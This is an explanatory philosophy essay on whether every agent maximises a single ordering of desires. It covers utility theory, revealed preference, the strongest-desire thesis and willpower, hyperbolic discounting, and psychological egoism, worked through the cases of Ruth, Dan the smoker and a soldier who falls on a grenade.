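# Does every agent maximise a single ordering of its desires?

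## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Philosophers and economists have long discussed the idea that an agent always does what it most wants. An agent is anything that acts for ends, such as a person or, on some accounts, an animal, a firm or a computer program. On this view, someone who gives money away wanted to give it more than to keep it, and everything that person does follows a single ranking of wants. Economists model consumers in roughly this way, decision theorists use a refined version as a standard of rational choice, and AI researchers have borrowed that version to describe and test machines. Critics reply that the idea is either false or empty. Who is right depends on what the claim means, and its defenders have meant at least four different things by it.

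Take a small case. Ruth's neighbour has an early flight, and at five on a Saturday morning Ruth gets out of a warm bed and drives him to the airport. A friend remarks that she did what she most wanted. The friend might mean any of these:

- The desire that was strongest in Ruth at that moment caused her to get up and drive. The strongest-desire thesis generalises this to every intentional act of every agent.
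- Her ultimate aim was her own good, perhaps an easy conscience or a favour in return. Psychological egoism is the claim that this holds of everyone, always.
- Her choices fit one ordering. Some single ranking of options puts whatever she picks at the top, or level with the top, each time she chooses.
- Ruth has such an ordering in her mind, and it produced the choices.

Each claim in this list follows from the one above it only with an added premise. Ruth's strongest desire may have been that her neighbour catch his plane. To get from there to egoism, one has to add that every desire for another person's good serves a further desire for one's own, which is what egoists and their opponents disagree about. Even if Ruth only ever seeks her own good, her choices may fit no single ordering, because she may judge her own good differently from one hour to the next or rank her options in a circle.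 To get to a single ordering, one has to add that she ranks all her options by her own good without gaps or circles, keeps the ranking fixed, and always chooses a top-ranked option.

An ordering can also fit a person's choices without existing in that person's head. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, the economist Samuelson (1970) pointed out that physicists can describe a ball rolling down a slope "as if" it minimised a certain quantity, and that nobody thinks the ball deliberates. The description is still useful to physicists. Showing that a ranking causes Ruth's choices, rather than just fitting them, requires evidence about what goes on inside her.

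### Desire and preference

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Someone who desires tea tends to put the kettle on, unless they are asleep or a stronger desire prevents it. Other theories hold that to desire something is to take pleasure in the prospect of it, or for it to seem good. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and John McDowell, hold that judging an act to be good or obligatory can move a person to act without any prior desire. If they are right, Ruth may have driven because she thought she ought to, and she did "what she most wanted" only if "want" covers every motive.

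A desire is ultimate (many philosophers say "intrinsic") if the agent wants the thing for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent wants it as a means to something else. One desire can be both. The encyclopedia's example is a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because worry would keep him awake. Egoism concerns only ultimate desires, so learning that Ruth felt pleased with herself on the drive home would not settle whether she was selfish.

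Desires also vary in strength, which philosophers usually explain as a desire's power to influence action. That power can fluctuate even when the desire seems to stay the same. For example, a person who wants a child to flourish may be less ready to help when tired and low. So even if a person always acted on their strongest desire, their actions over a week might show no stable ordering.

A preference, unlike a desire, always compares two things. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, observes that someone who hears "I prefer to ride my motorcycle" will ask what the speaker prefers it to. A preference ordering is a ranking of options that is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever the agent finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as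 C, the agent also finds A at least as good as C. An agent may have no view about how two options compare, which differs from being indifferent between them and violates completeness.

Transitivity can fail when a different feature decides each comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, and their other balls are equally nice. Box 2 beats box 3 only on the green ball, and box 3 beats box 1 only on the blue. A buyer who goes by these differences prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.

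Circular preferences can lose a person money. Imagine a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has A again but is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that she keeps paying regardless of what has already happened. At most, it gives people a reason to avoid circular preferences, but they may have them anyway.

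### From an ordering to numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers and options between which the agent is indifferent get equal numbers. Every preference ordering of finitely many options has one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* constructs one by letting U(x) be the number of options, including x itself, that x is at least as good as.

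Suppose x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. So x's tally includes everything counted in y's, and U(x) ≥ U(y).

Now suppose that x is not at least as good as y. By completeness, y is at least as good as x, so by the previous step y's tally includes everything in x's. It also includes y itself, which x's tally does not, so U(y) > U(x). Together the two steps show that U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y, so U is a utility function.

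Suppose Ruth has three options: drive the neighbour, pay for his taxi, or stay in bed. If she prefers driving to paying and paying to staying in bed, then driving gets 3 (it is at least as good as all three options), the taxi gets 2 and bed gets 1. If she were indifferent between the taxi and bed, driving would get 3 and the other two would get 2 each.

Only the order of these numbers matters, so 100, 7 and −2 would serve just as well. The 3 does not mean that driving is three times as good as bed, or that she enjoys it more. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal. The proof also works in reverse, since ranking options by any numbers assigned to them gives a complete and transitive ordering. So for finitely many options, "she maximises a utility function" and "she picks the top of an ordering" mean the same thing.

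An ordering of infinitely many options can lack a utility function. Border's example ranks the points of a plane by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. A utility function would have to give each value of the first coordinate its own separate interval of numbers. Each interval would contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that preferences are continuous, which roughly means that a small enough change in the options never reverses a strict preference.

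### Reading an ordering off choices

All of this takes the ordering as given, but an observer sees only what Ruth does. Before the mid-1930s, economists had no good way to infer the ordering from behaviour. Samuelson recalled that Austrian economists insisted that people maximise their utility. When asked what utility was, they answered that people would not have behaved as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson said that without utility, the argument reduces to "people do what they do". The friend's remark about Ruth has the same weakness if the friend would have made it whatever Ruth had done.

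Samuelson wanted to know which observations the theory rules out. In 1938 he proposed the approach now known as revealed preference, which infers an agent's preferences from what it chooses when other options were available. Its basic condition is the weak axiom: if an agent chooses A when B is available, it does not choose B from another set that contains A. (Where an agent finds two options equally acceptable, the axiom allows either, provided that it treats them as equals in both sets.)

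He first stated it for shopping. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and a shopper spends $10 on four apples and three loaves. Six apples and two loaves would also have cost $10. The next week apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and the shopper spends $14 on six apples and two loaves, though the first basket would have cost only $11. The shopper has chosen each basket when the other was affordable, so no fixed ranking without ties can explain both choices.

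The same test works on menus without prices. Ruth breaks the axiom if she drives when the taxi is also possible but stays in bed when it is not. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes state that, for a finite set of options and an agent's choices from every possible menu, some ordering fits those choices if and only if they satisfy the weak axiom. Suppose an agent takes A over B, B over C, and C over A when offered them in pairs. Whichever option it takes when offered all three, it has already rejected that option for one of the others, so it violates the axiom. If only the three paired choices are recorded, they don't violate the axiom, because no two of the menus have more than one option in common. For incomplete records like this, economists have stronger axioms that follow chains of choices.

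Passing the test doesn't show that an agent's preferences are sensible. Border imagines someone who dreads odd numbers and prefers $2 to $1,001, and $1,001 to $1. These preferences form a valid ordering, and choices that follow it count as rational in the economist's technical sense.

Border also raises the harder problem of what counts as a single choice. Suppose a diner has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. One observer sees three choices from the same menu, and another sees a single choice of a varied week. At the extreme, an observer can treat a whole life as the execution of one very detailed plan, but then there is only one observation and almost nothing to learn from it. A test can therefore refute the claim that one ordering fits all of an agent's choices only if it specifies beforehand what counts as the same option.

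Economists and philosophers also disagree about what an ordering inferred from choices describes. The economist Ken Binmore treats preferences as a record of patterns in choice and denies that they cause choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences are states of mind. One argument for his view is that people often choose an act for what they think it will lead to, so the same desires can produce different acts when beliefs differ. If Ruth had believed that the airline had cancelled the flight, she would have stayed in bed, even though her desires would have been the same. We therefore can't infer how she ranks outcomes from her choices without some account of her beliefs.

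### Ranking gambles

Ordinal numbers are of little help under risk. Suppose that Ruth's car might not start: whether she should rely on it or call the taxi depends on how much better she thinks driving is, and "3, 2, 1" contains no such information. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get it from preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, lists their four conditions as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. In plain words:

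- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same goes for any other odds that leave A and B an equal, non-zero chance.

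An agent meets these conditions if and only if one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This result is a representation theorem, a theorem which shows that choices or preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising some function.

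Continuity gives us a way to find the numbers. We can set the utility of driving at 1 and of bed at 0. If Ruth finds the taxi as good as a 70 per cent chance of driving and a 30 per cent chance of bed, the taxi gets 0.7. If the car has a 60 per cent chance of starting, and she goes to bed if it fails, the expected utility of relying on it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. This is below 0.7, so she calls the taxi. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but comparisons between differences in utility are now meaningful. They reflect the risks Ruth will accept and don't require measuring her pleasure.

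The theorem does not determine what an agent prefers. Andrews, who proposes tests of this kind for language models, warns that a model could pass all of them and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

### What "utility" came to mean

Nineteenth-century economists treated utility as a quantity of pleasure. They largely agreed that people choose in pursuit of it, so preferring X to Y meant getting more pleasure from X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, Vilfredo Pareto objected in the 1900s that nobody could measure this quantity accurately and that economists should make do with rankings. John Hicks and Roy Allen took the objection further in 1934. Four years later Samuelson set out to remove "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" by defining preference through choice alone. Most economists did not go that far and still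 think of preferences as mental evaluations. But they no longer use utility to explain preferences, and instead construct the utility function from them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also started from preferences when they brought back utilities that measure more than order.

"She maximises her own utility" sounds like an accusation because people still hear the old meaning of "utility". In the modern sense, it means that Ruth takes the option she ranks highest. "Her own" identifies whose ranking it is, and the neighbour's flight can be at the top of it. To conclude that she is selfish, one needs the extra premise that she ranks options by her own good. That premise is egoism, and no theorem about utility functions establishes it. Border notes a consequence for economists who judge policies by whether people get what they choose: people can want a thing and take no pleasure in it once they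 have it, so a policy that satisfies their wants may leave them no happier.

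## A smoker who refuses a cigarette: does the strongest desire always win?

Dan gave up smoking nine days ago. A colleague offers him a cigarette. He wants it badly but thinks it would be best not to have it, and he says no. If the strongest-desire thesis is true, his desire to abstain must have been stronger at that moment than his desire to smoke. But Dan might well say that he wanted the cigarette more than anything and refused it anyway.

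Philosophers often call the thesis the law of desire. Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, states it with two qualifications: a person will do what she most wants to do if she believes she is free to do it and does anything intentionally at all. Neither qualification excludes Dan's case, because he knew he could take the cigarette and refused it on purpose. Whether he is a counterexample depends on what makes one desire stronger than another.

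### What makes a desire strong

One obvious way to measure a desire's strength is by how intensely a person feels it. A craving for nicotine is urgent and hard to ignore, while a wish to be healthy at sixty is barely felt at lunchtime. If we measure strength this way, Dan's craving was his strongest desire and he didn't act on it, so the thesis is false.

Feeling may also be a poor measure of a desire's strength. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, the philosopher Burdman (2025) writes that he wants to see his daughter again more than almost anything, but that the desire stays in the background while he is confident that he will. If he came to believe that he might not, the feeling would become desperate, though he would want to see her no more than before. He also cites an experiment in which smokers reported stronger cravings when they expected to be able to smoke soon. On his reading,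 the sight of an open packet could sharpen Dan's craving without strengthening the underlying desire.

The strength of a desire might instead depend on how good the agent judges the desired thing to be. Dan judges it better to abstain, and he abstains, so this account fits what he does today. But if he relapses on Friday while still thinking he shouldn't smoke, he will be acting on the desire he rates lower. People often act against their own judgement, so the thesis is false on this account too.

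The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have proposed a kind of evaluation that the agent need not be aware of. On their theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward, which means that representing it helps to produce the signals from which the brain learns. The stronger the desire, the larger the reward. The claim that the strongest desire always wins is then substantive, because nothing in the theory guarantees that the larger reward will always win. Researchers could in principle test it by comparing Dan's learning signals for smoking and for abstaining and then seeing which he does. Burdman accepts that the power to shape learning is one way for a desire to be strong, but he objects to making it the only way, partly because the theory seems to imply that nobody is ever conscious of a desire.

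On the account most favourable to the thesis, the strength of a desire is its power to produce action. Mele (2013) takes this view in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, and he warns against confusing strength with intensity of feeling. He describes a psychiatrist who has a vivid urge to sleep with a patient. Her desire not to do so comes with little feeling, but it may have more influence over what she does. In this causal sense, Dan may well have wanted to abstain more than he wanted to smoke, however it felt.

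Burdman agrees that causal power matters but denies that it is the essence of a desire's strength. He also counts persistence and recurrence. A pregnant woman who has never much liked strawberries may crave them intensely for one afternoon, while a student may want a degree for years, including when asleep. Addicted people can typically resist each single craving, but the cravings return so often that abstaining is hard. Burdman concludes that strength has several dimensions and that none is privileged.

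If Burdman is right, "the strongest desire" doesn't refer to a particular desire until someone specifies a dimension of strength. Dan's craving may be more intense and recur more often than his desire to quit, yet have less power over what he does today. Burdman allows that one dimension can be the relevant one for a particular purpose, so defenders of the thesis can choose causal power. But they must then explain how to tell which desire has more of it.

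### Reid's objection

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid raised this problem in 1788, against writers who held that motives determine everything we do. In the modernised text *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (2004), he complains that they never explained what they meant by the strongest motive. A bribe of a thousand pounds is clearly a stronger motive than a bribe of a hundred, but money is much harder to compare with fame, or duty with ambition. We must measure strength either by success or by some other standard. If we use success, "the strongest motive wins" means only that the strongest motive is the strongest motive, and nothing follows from that. Dan's refusal would show that his desire to abstain was stronger, and smoking would have shown the opposite.

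Reid found two other standards for the strength of a motive and argued that the thesis is false by both. By what he called the animal test, the stronger motive is the one that takes more effort to resist. By the rational test, it is the one that our duty and our real happiness require us to follow. Dan's craving is stronger by the animal test, but he refuses the cigarette. Whenever he relapses, he acts against his reason for abstaining, which is stronger by the rational test.

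Richard Chappell reached much the same conclusion in a 2008 blog post, *Dimensions of Desire*, about a thesis he had once accepted. He called it "either trivial or false". It is trivial if we weight desires by their eventual effect on behaviour, and false if we weight them by felt intensity or by what the person endorses on reflection. Chappell also argued that the trivial version explains nothing. We couldn't tell what Dan wanted until we saw what he did. If a small change in the situation would have tipped his decision, it is doubtful that his desires had any settled strength beforehand. Saying that he refused because his desire to refuse was stronger would be like saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

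### Strength before the act

Defenders can reply that a motive's strength is what causes it to win. When one side of a balance goes down, we infer that its weight is heavier, but it was heavier before anyone put it there. Reid considered this reply and said that it assumes what it is meant to prove, that motives are the only causes of action. He preferred to compare motives with lawyers in court. A verdict for one side doesn't show that it had the more powerful lawyer, because the judge makes the decision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, he thought that rational motives work like advice, which a person is free to follow or ignore.

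This second objection is different from the charge of emptiness. The claim that motives alone cause Dan's actions, and that the outcome depends on strengths they already had, may be unproven, but it has content, since Reid himself thought it false. Burdman also uses an example from Mele to show that a desire can be stronger without leading to action. If lightning strikes a man and leaves him permanently unable to act, there is still a fact about which of his desires was stronger at the time, although he acted on none of them.

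We still need evidence of a desire's strength other than the act itself. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, argues that desires have several effects besides action. Good news about getting what we want pleases us, roughly in proportion to the strength of the desire. Desires also direct our attention to things we associate with what we want. So before anyone offers Dan a cigarette, an observer could note how pleased he is when he can run upstairs again, and how often he glances at the smokers by the door. Sinhababu presents his theory as a truth about human beings, not about every conceivable agent, and he accepts that it would be in doubt if people lacked the feelings it predicts.

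However, these signs do not rise and fall together. Sinhababu, following David Hume, holds that a vivid image of what we want intensifies the feelings that come with a desire more than it increases the desire's power to motivate. The smell of smoke might therefore make Dan much more uncomfortable but only slightly more likely to smoke. His pleasure and attention are evidence about the strength of his desires, but they are too imprecise to predict which of two nearly equal desires will win.

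A reader who commented on Chappell's post defended the thesis by comparing it with principles in science. "The survival of the fittest" also sounds trivial if the fittest are simply those that survive. And if a body doesn't accelerate as the known forces on it require, physicists look for another force, which is how they came to propose dark matter. The reader argued that such principles aren't testable but help scientists construct hypotheses that are. Chappell replied that evolutionary theory contains much more than the slogan, and asked which testable hypotheses come from the thesis that don't also come from the weaker claim that desires have some motivational force. He didn't think the law about forces was trivial, and thought it had so much support that a single contrary measurement was more likely to be mistaken than the law.

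Physicists can calculate the gravitational pull on a planet from masses and distances before they observe how it moves. Biologists can predict that dark moths will do better than pale ones on dark bark, where birds find them harder to see. A comparable theory of desire would need to predict the strength of Dan's craving from facts such as the time since his last cigarette, and then predict whether he will give in. If the theorist adds a hidden desire after each failed prediction, Reid's objection applies again.

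Barnes (2019) noted in *An Argument for the Law of Desire* that nobody in the debate had tried to argue for the law, and set out to do so. In his formulation, agents always act on their strongest motivation for immediate action. He thinks the law threatens human freedom because it would greatly limit people's ability to act otherwise, given their motives. Barnes grants that Sripada's theory of willpower provides a counterexample to the version his argument supports, but contends that a reformulated version survives. The original version is not empty, since someone can describe a counterexample to it, and neither is the reformulated one, provided it still rules out some possible behaviour.

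### Resisting a desire while it is strongest

The theory Barnes had in mind is an answer to a puzzle about self-control. Suppose Dan's strongest desire, in the causal sense, is to smoke. According to the law, he will smoke, and he won't try to stop himself, because trying is not what he most wants to do. Now suppose his strongest desire is to abstain. Then he will abstain, and it is hard to see what he needs willpower for.

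The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith accepted the law and concluded that resisting a current strongest desire is never an action. In their example, Frog and Toad are eating cookies. They care more about their health than about immediate pleasure, but the sight and smell make eating more cookies their strongest desire. Then, without intending to, they picture the cookies as lumps of fat, and the desire fades. The thought may come from habit or from their nature. In the same way, Dan might suddenly remember his father's cough.

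Sripada objects that willpower usually feels like something we do, since we urge ourselves on and feel the effort. He also cites several dozen brain-imaging studies in which participants looked at frightening or disgusting pictures after learning to control their reactions, for example by viewing a scene as a detached observer. A cue before each picture showed whether they should do so. When they did, greater activity in a network of prefrontal areas went with less activity in areas involved in emotion and with weaker negative feelings. Since participants could do this on cue, at least some self-control is intentional. However, the studies don't show that a weaker desire can defeat a stronger one.

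Mele keeps a version of the law and still makes room for deliberate resistance. He points out that Kennett and Smith stated it too strictly when they held that whatever people do intentionally, they want to do it more than anything else they believe they can do. Someone who pedals an exercise bike while reading an email and listening to the radio does three things intentionally, and she can't want each of them more than the other two. Mele suggests instead that people who act intentionally always do, or at least attempt, what they are most motivated to do at that moment, though they may do other things as well. A man who most wants to keep watching golf on television can also tell himself to get up and go back to work, and this command may change what he most wants.

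Mele also thinks that people can stop themselves before they act. A driver who is about to turn left can hold back when a dog runs into the road, because even an intention to act at once takes a moment to produce movement. Dan could use such a moment to say "don't" to himself just before he reaches for the packet. On Mele's view, if the command works, it makes Dan's desire to abstain the stronger one by the time he refuses.

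Sripada thinks people can do more than this. He imagines Mike, who has feared dogs since childhood, when a Labrador bit him. Mike is on his boss's sofa when her Labrador walks in and paws at his legs. For several minutes his strongest desire is to run out of the room, but he deliberately stays on the sofa throughout.

To explain how this is possible, Sripada divides the mind into two motivational systems. A deliberative system reasons about what would be best overall, and an emotional system produces fears, hungers and cravings. Only the deliberative system can exercise willpower, and emotional desires add no motivation for or against exercising it. Dan's desire to abstain therefore has to outweigh only other deliberative desires, such as a wish to avoid the effort. If it does, it activates regulatory processes that suppress the craving or prevent it from causing movement. If these processes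 are powerful enough, Dan refuses the cigarette even though his craving is stronger than his desire to abstain.

A critic may reply that the power of these processes is part of the strength of Dan's desire to abstain. Sripada answers with two cases. In the first, a man who wants to raise a heavy load presses a button on a forklift. The forklift lifts the load, and nobody would count its power as part of the strength of his desire. In the second, Sally, who is on a diet, uses willpower on Monday to refuse a slice of pie. On Tuesday, someone secretly gives her a drug that weakens only her regulatory circuits. She wants to keep to her diet just as much and makes the same attempt to resist, but she eats the pie. The critic would have to say that her desire to diet was weaker on Tuesday, which seems wrong.

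Sripada's main evidence that such contests occur comes from exposure therapy, in which people with phobias face what they fear. He describes Paul, who once gave up his dream job because he would have had to use a glass lift. After a dozen sessions, Paul climbs down the fire escape of a twenty-storey building in a harness. Patients like him often rate their distress above 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Sripada infers that Paul's strongest desire throughout the climb is to get away from the height.

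Mele finds this evidence weak. Distress ratings measure how the climb feels, and therapists teach their patients that a racing heart does not mean danger. Paul has also changed a great deal since he refused to use the lift. Mele asks us to imagine that someone could measure motivation exactly. On his hypothesis, Paul's motivation to take the next step down might be 51 and his motivation not to take it 49. On Sripada's hypothesis the numbers would be reversed, but a high distress rating is consistent with both hypotheses.

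Mele also doubts that willpower belongs only to the deliberative system. A boy who thinks it would be best not to join a burglary may master his fear and pick the lock, apparently using willpower against his own judgement. But Mele admits that a weaker desire might sometimes win because of a bias in the processes that turn desires into attempts. Haas (2020), in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, also draws on computational models and neuroscience to describe a mind with several systems, but concludes that nobody can overcome a desire while it is strongest. The claim that the mind has several systems is therefore not enough to settle the question in Sripada's favour.

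Mele quotes the philosopher Randolph Clarke on what better evidence might look like. Abe thinks it better to do A than B, but every sign suggests that he wants to do B more. After a change in his brain he does A, although he is still just as tempted by B and daydreams about it as often. Everything except the act would then indicate that the weaker desire had won. Nobody has produced a clear case of this kind, so in the causal sense the thesis is substantive and still open.

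### From one moment to the next

Suppose Mele's version of the law is true, and Dan always does, or tries to do, what he is most strongly motivated to do at the time. A single ordering may still not fit his choices over a fortnight. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people and other animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, meaning that a reward's value falls steeply over a short delay and more gently as the delay grows. In a simple version, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of A/(1 + D).

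Suppose the pleasure of a cigarette on Friday is worth 50 to Dan when he smokes it. If he abstains, he will breathe more easily on Monday, which will be worth 100 to him then. Ten days before Friday, the cigarette is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the easier breathing is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so Dan prefers to abstain and can sincerely promise to. On Friday, the cigarette is worth 50/1 = 50 and the easier breathing 100/4 = 25, so he prefers to smoke. His preference switches two days before Friday, when each is worth 50/3 = 100/6, or about 16.7. The rewards and their dates have stayed the same, and Dan has learned nothing new about either.

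The reversal happens because the extra three days matter more when the first reward is close. They raise the divisor from 11 to 14 ten days before, but from 1 to 4 on Friday. Discounting at a constant daily rate would not cause a reversal. If each day of delay took a tenth off the value, smoking and abstaining would be worth about 17.4 and 25.4 ten days before, and 50 and 72.9 on Friday. Their ratio would be the same every day, so Dan would prefer to abstain throughout.

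Hyperbolic discounting gives Dan a complete and transitive ranking at every moment, because it assigns each option a number. His strongest desire can win every time. But ten days ahead he ranks Monday's easier breathing above Friday's cigarette, and on Friday he ranks the cigarette higher. He would abstain if he could make a binding choice ten days ahead, but smoke if he faced the same choice on Friday. No fixed ranking that puts one of these outcomes strictly above the other can explain both choices.

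A defender of the single ordering can describe the options differently. Perhaps Dan is ranking "50 now" against "100 in three days", and earlier "50 in ten days" against "100 in thirteen", rather than Friday's cigarette against Monday's easier breathing. The formula A/(1 + D) ranks these four different options in one unchanging order. This is Border's problem about what counts as the same option. The redescription isn't arbitrary here, since it captures a real regularity in how Dan treats delay. But Dan still has no lasting ranking of what he wants to happen on that Friday and Monday.

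People who know this about themselves take precautions. Mele describes someone who decides on Wednesday to work late on Friday and expects to be tempted by the pub. He emails his friends that he won't be coming, knowing they will make fun of him if he turns up. Dan could similarly pay a colleague £5, ten days ahead, to keep cigarettes away from him that Friday. When Friday came, he might pay another £5 to cancel the arrangement. He would have acted on his strongest desire both times, and spent £10 to end up with no arrangement.

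Conversely, an agent's choices can fit a single ordering even if it doesn't always act on its strongest desire. If Sripada is right about willpower, Dan could refuse every cigarette for a year even though his strongest desire each time was to smoke. An ordering that put abstaining above smoking would then fit all of those choices.

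## A soldier who dies to save others: is acting on one's own desire selfish?

Owen throws himself on a grenade that lands in his trench, and the explosion kills him but spares the men around him. When a grenade lands in another trench, Miles pushes the man beside him onto it. Suppose the strongest-desire thesis is true, so both men did what they most wanted to do at that moment. Most people would still say Miles acted selfishly and Owen didn't. A psychological egoist disagrees about Owen, and holds that if he wanted his comrades to live, he wanted it only as a means to his own good.

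The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* names Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham as arguably the only major philosophers to endorse egoism explicitly, but says that economists and psychologists have often assumed it in their work. Bentham's version, psychological hedonism, holds that people ultimately want only to gain pleasure and avoid pain. Egoism allows that people may be bad at looking after themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) explains that a person who gives in to temptation may still be aiming at his own good but fail to act on that aim.

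### Whose desire it is and what it is for

The simplest argument for egoism is that Owen acted on his own desire, so he was trying to satisfy his own desire. A person who tries to satisfy his own desires is seeking his own satisfaction, which is what selfish people do. The same reasoning applies to every intentional act, so everyone is always selfish.

Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, accepts that every voluntary act comes from the agent's own motives but denies that this makes every act selfish. He argues that the premise is true by definition, so nothing follows from it about the content of those motives. The egoist has to show that all motives are selfish, which is a factual claim about people. According to Feinberg, a motive is selfish because of what it aims at, but the ownership argument is only about whose motive it is. If that argument were right, an act could be unselfish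 only if the agent had no motive for it.

The argument is weaker than it sounds because "satisfaction" has two meanings. A desire is satisfied when the desired thing happens, but a person feels satisfied only if he is alive and pleased about it. The two usually occur together, but in Owen's case only the first did. He wanted his comrades to survive, and they did, but by then he was dead and felt nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams made the same distinction between wanting the satisfaction of one's desire and wanting one's own satisfaction, and only someone who always wants the second is an egoist.

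An egoist can rescue the argument by defining a person's interest as the satisfaction of all their desires, whatever they are for. Every intentional act is then self-interested, but only by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Owen and Miles would be equally selfish, since both did what they most desired. We would need a new word for the obvious difference between them. Egoists also intend their theory to be refutable in principle, but no observation could refute this version.

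Some desires have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is for a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in the cathedral, and who might arrange for it in his will. Some people ruin themselves to hurt an enemy. Feinberg thinks such malice is no more selfish than kindness, and reports that Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, regretted that people are not more selfish. If such desires are ever ultimate, egoism is false, even if nobody has ever wanted another person's good for its own sake.

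### Butler's argument from pleasure

Egoists often point out that people enjoy doing good. According to one story, Abraham Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that selfishness prompts every good deed, when they passed a sow whose piglets were drowning in the mud. Lincoln stopped the coach and pulled them out. His companion asked where the selfishness was. Lincoln replied that he had done it for his own peace of mind, because he would have had none all day if he had left the sow worrying.

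Lincoln got peace of mind, but that doesn't show he acted in order to get it. Feinberg borrows William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

Butler had gone further in 1726 and argued that the pleasure is evidence against egoism. People enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. Similarly, Feinberg argues, Lincoln could not have got peace of mind from saving the piglets if he had been indifferent to what happened to them. He must already have wanted something other than his own happiness. C. D. Broad thought Butler had refuted egoism so thoroughly that his arguments might seem unnecessary to a modern reader.

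The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson disagree. They accept that the pleasure of eating shows that the eater had a desire for food. But the desire for food may itself have come from an ultimate desire for pleasure:

desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Everything Butler observed is consistent with this chain. Lincoln may likewise have wanted the piglets to live only because he wanted to stop feeling bad. To rule this out, Butler would have to add that the desire for food, or for the piglets' safety, is ultimate, which the egoist denies.

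The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that even if the pleasure of helping depends on an ultimate desire, that desire might be for power over how things turn out, which the helper satisfies by being the one who helps. And some pleasures seem to need no earlier desire. Feinberg himself distinguishes the pleasant sensation of a hot bath from the satisfaction of getting what one wanted, and only the satisfaction presupposes a desire.

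He argues separately against the view that satisfaction is all we want. That satisfaction would be of our desires, which would themselves be desires for satisfaction, and so on without end. A creature with no other desire would have nothing to satisfy. However, an egoist can avoid this regress by allowing ultimate desires for pleasant sensations, power or a long life, which are all still desires for the agent's own good.

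The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Butler's argument works better against one common defence of egoism than against egoism itself. Given that argument, the fact that Lincoln felt better afterwards does not prove that he was selfish. The encyclopedia also describes a more recent dispute about hedonism, which Carolyn Morillo defended on the ground that the part of the brain that drives action also produces pleasure. Timothy Schroeder replied by citing experiments in which Kent Berridge and colleagues manipulated rats' brains and found that a rat's motivation to get something can be separated from its liking for it.

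### What Owen could have gained

To make a substantive claim about Owen, an egoist has to name the benefit Owen wanted. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, list several candidates for a soldier who dives on a grenade. He may have wanted to escape the guilt and shame of letting others die, to win the admiration of the survivors, or to earn a reward in the next life. He may also have misjudged the situation and never expected to be killed. They add that seeing other people in danger is distressing and that helping them is one way to stop the distress, a motive that could be present in almost any emergency.

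Owen's death makes most of these explanations harder to believe. If he didn't expect an afterlife, he couldn't look forward to enjoying anyone's admiration. Relief from distress would have lasted a fraction of a second. Avoiding guilt is a more promising explanation, because he could do that by dying. Suppose death scores 0. If Owen thought that guilt would make the rest of his life worth −10 to him, dying was better for him. If he thought that his life would be worth +10 even with the guilt, dying was worse, and the egoist needs another explanation.

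The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that some soldiers may expect unbearable guilt but sees no reason to think that all of them do. It also suggests that a man who would feel guilty may already want to do what is right for its own sake. The egoist could answer that guilt is only a fear of punishment left over from childhood. Even if Owen had lived to explain his motives, his account would not settle the matter, because people often can't report their motives accurately. Feinberg concedes that every apparently unselfish act might have a hidden selfish motive, but he says the egoist would need a great deal of evidence to show that every one does.

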